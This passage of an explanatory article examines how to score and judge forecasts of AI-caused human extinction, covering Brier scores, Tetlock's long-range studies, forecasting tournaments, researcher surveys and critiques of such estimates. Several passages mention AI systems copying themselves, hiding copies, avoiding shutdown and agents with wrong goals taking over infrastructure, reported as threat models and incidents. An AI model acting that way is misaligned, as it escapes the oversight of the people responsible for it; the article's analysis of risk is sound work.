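Readers can set aside motives and ask how well the people on each side predict. Philip Tetlock, a psychologist at the University of Pennsylvania, has collected experts' forecasts since the 1980s and compared them with what happened. His research popularised the word "superforecaster" for someone with an unusually accurate record on short-range questions. Forecasts of human extinction are much harder to judge this way.

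### Keeping score

The usual measure of a forecast's accuracy is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier devised in 1950. It is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A perfect forecast scores 0 and a certain but wrong one scores 1, so lower is better.

| Forecaster | Monday (rain) | Tuesday (dry) | Wednesday (dry) | Average score |
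|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 80%, scores 0.04 | 30%, scores 0.09 | 10%, scores 0.01 | 0.05 |
| Always says 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Always certain | 100%, scores 0 | 0%, scores 0 | 100%, scores 1 | 0.33 |

The third forecaster was right on two days out of three but still scored worse than the one who always said 50%. Exaggerating also worsens a forecaster's expected score. Someone who thinks rain is 70% likely can expect a score of 0.21 for saying 70% and a worse score of 0.30 for saying 100%.

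Results from three days could be luck, but over hundreds of forecasts we can check whether the events a person gives a 20% chance happen about a fifth of the time.

### Why nobody can score an extinction forecast in time

Hubinger's forecast of a more than 10% chance of human extinction within a decade runs until September 2036. Suppose a sceptic puts the chance at 0.1%. If people are still alive then, a forecast of 10% will have a Brier score of 0.01 and the sceptic's will have 0.000001, where lower is better. If humanity is extinct, nobody will be left to calculate the scores. The sceptic's forecast will therefore score better whenever anyone can compare the two, even if 10% was the right probability.

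Humanity's survival would be only weak evidence about who was right. If one forecast gave a 10% chance of extinction between 2026 and 2036 and another gave a chance close to zero, a reader who started out thinking they were equally likely to be correct should, in 2036, still give the 10% forecast a 47% chance of being correct. This is because humanity would have a 90% chance of surviving even if that forecast were correct. Forecasters usually handle this problem by pooling many questions, but humanity can go extinct only once. Governments would have to decide what to do about the danger before enough time had passed to settle the question.

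The best available evidence therefore comes from long-range forecasts of events less drastic than human extinction. Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* says that most arguments about such forecasts rely on anecdotes, with believers listing predictions that look prescient and doubters listing failures. The ideal study would ask many people to forecast the answers to many questions, then wait at least ten years to check them.

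### Forecasts from 1988 and 1997

In 1988 Tetlock asked 13 people how likely each of about twenty countries was to declare itself a nuclear power within 5, 10 and 25 years. In 1997 he asked 34 people the same question, and also whether various borders would change through secession, war or negotiation. After the last forecast period ended in 2022, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues scored the forecasts in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (2023).

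Specialists in nuclear proliferation did better than well-educated generalists, with an average Brier score of 0.034 against 0.057. They also beat a formula that gave every country the rate of change that later occurred, which nobody could have known in advance. When specialists gave a country more than a 50% chance of going nuclear, they were wrong 23% of the time, compared with 45% for the generalists. The specialists overestimated the danger they studied, as Tetlock and colleagues had suspected, but by less than everyone else.

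Expertise didn't help people make predictions about borders. Specialists scored 0.097 and generalists 0.092, and errors grew about two and a half times as fast as they did for nuclear weapons as the predictions looked further ahead. Whether experts can predict events 25 years ahead therefore seems to depend on the subject. AI extinction has less in common with nuclear proliferation than its place on lists of global risks suggests, because proliferation specialists could study earlier weapons programmes.

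The study is weak evidence for any general claim. Only 4 of the 13 people in 1988 and 11 of the 34 in 1997 were proliferation specialists, and they spent about a minute on each country. Tetlock and colleagues chose slow-changing subjects to give forecasters a fair chance, and acknowledge that the period was calm.

One question from 1997 came closer to extinction. Participants estimated the chance that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat.

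| Period from 1997 | Proliferation specialists | Others |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 5% | 13% |
| 25 years | 11% | 18% |
| 50 years | 29% | 30% |
| 100 years | 40% | 42% |

No nuclear war happened by 2022, so the specialists scored better. If one had broken out by 2007, they would have scored worse, at 0.85 against the others' 0.73. Over a century the two groups hardly differed, so knowing which group did better at shorter range does not help in choosing between their long-range estimates.

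For rare catastrophes, Tetlock and colleagues recommend a different rule, the logarithmic score, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that a forecaster gave to what actually happened. Lower scores are better. Someone who gave 0.1% to a nuclear war that then broke out would score 6.9, and someone who gave it 10% would score 2.3. Their Brier scores, 0.998 and 0.81, are much closer together. The logarithmic score therefore gives forecasters a stronger reason not to dismiss a disaster, but no one could calculate it after a disaster that killed everyone.

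### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

In 2022, Tetlock and others asked forecasters how likely human extinction was. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* describes the tournament, which ran from June to October and brought together 169 superforecasters and experts on dangers such as AI, nuclear war and engineered diseases. They made forecasts alone, discussed them in teams, and could win money for accuracy and for persuasive explanations.

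The organisers could not wait until 2100 to award prizes, so for questions about the distant future they used reciprocal scoring, which rewards people for accurately predicting the other group's answers. People who are good at this also tend to be good at short-range forecasting, but nobody knows whether they are better at forecasting a century ahead.

The median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. Individual answers varied far more, from about one in a million at the 5th percentile to 37% at the 95th, excluding the few people who answered zero. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that four months of discussion did not materially change either side's views. This puzzled the researchers, because participants had good reason to share their best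 arguments and learn from each other's.

Perhaps the debate failed because neither side could be proved wrong. *The promises and pitfalls of long-term forecasting* argues that the tournament's long-range answers are more like opinion polls than predictions. A superforecaster may have learned from thousands of resolved questions that dramatic change is rare, but gets no such feedback on the end of humanity. Big Think reports that it will take 10 to 20 years to start learning whether people who forecast the near future well also forecast the distant future well.

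The institute then studied a smaller group with more extreme disagreements. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues (2024) recruited 22 people for *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. Some were domain experts worried about AI, and the rest were sceptics, mainly superforecasters. Both groups were asked to look for questions that would be resolved by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds about the risk by 2100.

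| Median estimate | More worried group | More sceptical group |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 tournament: extinction caused by AI by 2100 | 3% | 0.38% |
| Collaboration: existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100 | 20% | 0.12% |
| Collaboration: AI severely harms humanity within 1,000 years | 40% | 30% |

The two groups did not move substantially closer. One of the best questions they found was whether independent evaluators would conclude that AI could copy itself, gather resources and avoid shutdown. Rosenberg and colleagues expected the answer to close the gap by about one percentage point out of twenty. If so, we should not have expected the 2026 break-in by OpenAI's model, though alarming, to resolve much of the disagreement between people like these.

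The groups agreed on more than you would expect from the headline figures. Both put the chance of very powerful AI by 2100 at roughly nine in ten, and both thought AI quite likely to do severe harm within a thousand years, including extinction or large falls in population or well-being. The sceptics mostly doubted that a catastrophe would come this century. They thought the worried group had too little evidence for predicting such a drastic change. The worried group thought past experience was a poor guide to what would happen when a more capable kind of mind arrived. It would be hard to test either view by 2030.

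### Nearly everyone expected too little of AI

Some of the forecasts about AI itself can now be checked. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave about a 2% chance that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the experts gave about 9%. AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. The experts were closer, but both groups had thought it unlikely.

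In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored a wider range of forecasts, including his own, against 18 months of progress. Todd co-founded the careers organisation 80,000 Hours. The table shows some of the results. The "time horizon" is the length of task that AI completes 80% of the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need.

| Subject | Forecast | What happened |
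|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Time horizon | 3 hours by the end of 2026 (most forecasters) | 3 hours in April 2026 |
| Combined yearly revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
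| AI solves a famous open problem in mathematics | About 2054 (median of over 1,000 researchers, December 2024) | OpenAI published a solution in September 2026 |

Most people's forecasts for the two tests were lower than Todd's and therefore further off. Superforecasters and the general public did worst. AI experts did better but still expected progress to be slower than it was, and only the leaders of AI companies expected slightly too much. Todd had argued in early 2025 that AI matching people at most tasks could plausibly arrive by 2030, so the results suit his position. But the benchmark scores and dates are public, and he was harsh about his own mistakes.

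Even specialists disagreed widely about how likely AI was to solve a major mathematics problem. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports on a 2025 survey that asked experts about the Millennium Prize Problems, seven famous questions that each carry a million-dollar reward. A quarter of the experts put the chance that AI would solve one by 2040 at about 81%, while another quarter put it at only 30%. In September 2026, OpenAI published an AI system's solution to one of the seven.

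Forecasters did better on the effects of AI on society. Most expected no large change in GDP or employment by late 2026, and there has been none. Hinton made the opposite mistake in 2016, when he predicted that computers would replace radiologists within five years. AI did learn to read scans, and around a hundred such systems now have federal approval. Townhall's *The 'Godfather of AI' Was Wrong* (2026) quotes his two explanations for the error, that cheaper readings led hospitals to order more scans and that he had based his idea of the job on one former student who only read scans. His error suggests that a correct forecast of what AI can do may lead to a wrong forecast of what will follow. This is a narrower conclusion than the article's, which is that the error is a reason to distrust calls for regulation.

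In 2020 the researcher Ajeya Cotra made an influential forecast of when AI would reach human level, based on how much computing power it would take to match the human brain and how fast companies were acquiring it. According to Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, most of her assumptions held up, including that adding computing power would keep improving AI. But her date, in the 2050s, now looks about twenty years too late. In 2022 she revised it to 2040.

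These errors matter most for people who thought extinction unlikely because AI would advance slowly, and who ought to raise their estimates. The errors matter less for the sceptics in the collaboration, who already expected very powerful AI this century, and they aren't direct evidence about whether people could control it. The institute's continuing panel may eventually give better evidence. Insider.gr's *Bloomberg* (2026), a Greek version of a Bloomberg article, says that the panel was asked in late spring about the chance of an AI catastrophe killing at least a tenth of the world's population. Because the panel's members also make many short-range predictions about AI, readers will be able to see what the more accurate forecasters thought about the chance of catastrophe.

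### What surveys of AI researchers can show

The best-known expert figure, 5%, comes from a survey of 2,778 researchers that AI Impacts ran in 2023, reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler, Stewart and others, 2024). AI Impacts asked them how probable it was that future AI advances would end in "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 5%, but the mean was 16.2% because a minority gave very high figures.

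Headlines reported the survey result as a 5% chance that AI would wipe out humanity. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* criticises the survey and describes how widely that version spread. The question also covered outcomes in which people survive but are left powerless, so a researcher could answer 5% while thinking extinction itself was much less likely.

Grace and colleagues asked some researchers how likely AI was to cause a catastrophe, and asked others about a catastrophe caused by people's inability to control AI. The second group's median was higher, at 10%, which is inconsistent because losing control is only one of the ways AI could cause a catastrophe. YouGov had found the same error, called the conjunction fallacy, when it asked the public about nuclear weapons. Depending on the question, between 38% and 51% of researchers gave a catastrophe caused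 by AI at least a 10% chance.

AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* reports a newer survey, from December 2024, that found more worry. Portfolio's Hungarian report *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) gives the details. The median answer to the general question had doubled to 10%, and the mean was 18.3%. Researchers expected machines to be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042, five years earlier than in the previous round. When asked about automating every occupation instead, they gave 2098. The 56-year gap suggests that many respondents did not have a settled forecast.

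AI Impacts invited researchers at 19,874 email addresses and received 2,052 replies, a response rate of about 10%. Roughly 760 respondents, half of those who answered the question but only about 4% of those invited, put the chance of catastrophe at 10% or more. If concerned researchers were more likely to reply, the true share in the field is somewhere between those figures. The survey could also understate concern, because it missed many people at the leading companies, which now publish less in the journals and conferences AI Impacts used to build its list. Katja Grace, who leads the survey, defends its methods in AI Impacts' *FAQ* and says misunderstandings have led people to underrate it.

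The effect of selection is obvious in more extreme cases. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports that the Harvard audience that came to hear Soares answered an adapted version of the 2023 question before his talk, and their average estimate was about three times the researchers'. Asking people what worries them most can make concern look lower. Portfolio cites a study of over 4,000 AI researchers in which only 3% named existential risk as their main worry in answer to an open-ended question.

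More recent surveys have smaller or looser samples:

- Svenska Dagbladet asked 50 Nordic researchers about extinction or a comparable loss of control by 2050. Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof* reports that three mathematics professors put it at 60% to 80%, others called the risk low, and a third group said nobody knew enough to give a figure.
- A panel of 272 experts run from MIT judged 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk more than 10% likely to cause a catastrophe by 2030. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* explains that losses of over $100 billion counted as a catastrophe, so the result says little about extinction.
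- More than half of the AI researchers in a survey described by Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, wanted to slow or stop the development of the most advanced AI.

In December 2024, only 34% of respondents to AI Impacts' survey said a slower pace of AI progress would make them most optimistic, and the same share preferred a faster one. Researchers' opinions may have shifted by November 2026, though the two surveys asked different people different questions.

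Hanania notes in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* that in the December 2024 answers, a quarter of researchers gave 1% or less and a quarter gave 25% or more. He concludes that the field can't agree on anything, so an outsider has no consensus to trust. Field's survey suggests a reason for the split. Most of the experts saw AI either as a tool that people can control or as an agent that they may not be able to control, and those less familiar with safety research tended to be less concerned. Averaging two opposed views may produce a figure that hardly anyone holds, so a median of 10% is better evidence that many researchers take the danger seriously than that the danger is 10%.

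### Should governments use these numbers?

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that forecasters have no sound basis for putting a probability on human extinction from AI. Insurers can estimate the risk of a car crash from records of past crashes, but there are no past AI extinctions to count. Astronomers can calculate an asteroid's path from the laws of physics, but nobody has a comparable theory of advanced AI. That leaves personal judgment, and Narayanan and Kapoor think that expressing it as a number makes it look more scientific than it is.

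Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that a good record on ordinary questions shows any skill with tiny probabilities. Someone who says 1% whenever the true chance is 0.1% worsens their average Brier score by less than 0.0001, which is too little to notice. A forecaster could therefore exaggerate every remote danger tenfold and keep an excellent reputation. Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that estimates of extinction from AI are too high, partly because people who believe in the danger are the most likely to study it. They argue that governments should justify restrictions on people's freedom with reasons that sceptics could accept, and they prefer policies that make sense under many different estimates, such as requiring companies to be more open.

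Defenders of these estimates reply that governments have to judge the risk whether or not they write down a number. A government that leaves AI companies alone is acting as if the danger is small. Numbers also make disagreements visible, since two advisers who both call the risk "serious" may discover that one means 1% and the other 40%. The criticism applies equally to low figures, because the superforecasters' 0.38% is no more based on past extinctions than the experts' 3%.

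Narayanan and Kapoor are right that nobody should base a law on the difference between 3% and 5%. But the estimates probably carry some information. Tetlock's proliferation specialists had no formal theory and few past cases, yet their 25-year forecasts were more accurate than the generalists'. The policies that Narayanan and Kapoor favour will also seem worthwhile only to someone who thinks the danger is not negligible. The estimates can support that belief, even if they cannot justify halting AI development.

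In *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024), David Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, argues against one of the ideas behind these predictions, that AI will improve itself ever faster. Good ideas get harder to find as a field matures. Improving computer chips at their historical pace, for example, takes about 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. Self-improving AI could run into the same difficulty, or be held up by the slowest part of the process, such as building data centres.

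One reply is that companies can copy AI researchers but not human ones, so needing 18 times as many might not slow them much. Another is that recent progress hasn't slowed as expected, as Todd's scoring illustrates, although 18 months of fast progress can't rule out a later limit. Cappelen and colleagues would add that enough human-level systems could be dangerous even without such an explosion.

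Thorstad's other main criticism is of the claim that reducing extinction risk has enormous value because of all the people who could live in the future. In *High Risk, Low Reward* (2023), he points out that a high risk undermines this claim if it continues. If the chance of extinction is 20% every century, humanity can expect to survive about four more centuries. Removing all the danger from this century alone would raise that to only five. With a 2% risk per century, doing so would also add one century, raising the total from 49 to 50.

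People who work on extinction risk therefore need a second prediction, that the danger will fall sharply once humanity gets through the present period. Many believe this, often because they expect a safe superintelligence to protect people from other threats. Thorstad finds the arguments for it weak. But his calculation does not bear on whether AI will kill everyone, and people alive now would have a strong reason to prevent that even if humanity had only one more century left.

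### Six tests

A reader can still sort better predictions from worse ones without knowing whether they will come true. These questions apply equally to forecasts of extinction and to assurances that it won't happen:

1. How would it happen? A prediction with stated steps lets critics attack each one.
2. By when? Nobody can ever show that a prediction without a date was wrong.
3. On what conditions? A forecast that assumes companies will carry on as they are is different from one that allows for new laws.
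4. What should people see first? If a prediction is true, something should usually happen earlier that would be unlikely otherwise.
5. Did the people who agree with it reach their views separately?
6. Has the forecaster published earlier estimates, and changed them when they turned out wrong?

The fourth question is the most useful and the most often neglected. In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) developed a method in which experts break a distant question about AI into nearer ones and say how far each answer would change their estimate. For example, someone who puts the risk at 10% might give a 30% chance that AI systems will start hiding copies of themselves by 2030. She says she will raise her estimate to 24% if this happens and lower it to 4% if it doesn't. Her current 10% is the average of the two, weighted by how likely each is. In 2030, other people can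 check whether she changed her estimate as she said she would.

Hubinger's prediction does well on the first two questions. The Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) describes the mechanism he and other researchers have in mind. People hand more decisions to AI agents and lose oversight of them, and agents with the wrong goals could hack computer systems, make biological weapons or take over essential infrastructure. The forecast has a deadline of 2036. But the reported figure comes with no conditions, so it is unclear whether it accounts for the slowdown that Amodei called for that week.

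He also didn't say beforehand which early events would raise his 10% estimate, or whose absence would lower it. The Hugging Face incident that summer, which the newspaper says involved a swarm of 700 AI agents, fits the mechanism, but he hadn't named such an event as a test. Support for the figure is also not very independent. International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* reports that Hinton told the BBC a 10% chance within a decade was not an unreasonable estimate, and added that "Nobody knows how to estimate it". Hinton had given similar odds before, so his opinion lends the figure some support, but he was reacting to a number already in the news.

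Yudkowsky and Soares have the opposite strengths. They state their condition in their title, and they give no date.

In *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity*, Marcus approvingly quotes the writer Casey Mock, who says that the predictions of the "doomer community" have been wrong almost without exception. Mock's explanation is that these forecasters treat politics as stable and people as rational, so they fail to foresee impulsive or dishonest officials. Such assumptions do lead to bad forecasts, and Hinton's mistake about radiologists is a milder example of the same weakness. But this weakness doesn't make extinction less likely, because reckless officials could just as easily mishandle a dangerous AI.

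Mock gives no date or conditions for the future, so only the claim about the past can be checked, and it has held up poorly. Todd cites an estimate from the AI Futures blog that AI has advanced 70% to 90% as fast as in *AI 2027*, a scenario that many people had thought absurdly aggressive. One of its two endings is human extinction. Todd also recalls that in July 2025 Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was one of the few people to foresee how far AI would get in mathematics, and that Marcus called his forecast "pure fantasy". Marcus is more convincing when he says that warnings about imminent superintelligence have helped to sell AI. He also worries about the use of unreliable systems in war, but neither point bears on whether a more capable system would escape control.

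Hubinger's prediction gives the reader more to check than Marcus's, though his 10% figure has little support beyond his judgment. Both could make their predictions easier to check with little effort. Hubinger could say what his figure would be if the companies stopped training larger models until 2030, and what he would expect to see by 2028 if he is wrong. Marcus could say in advance what result would persuade him that human-level AI is close.
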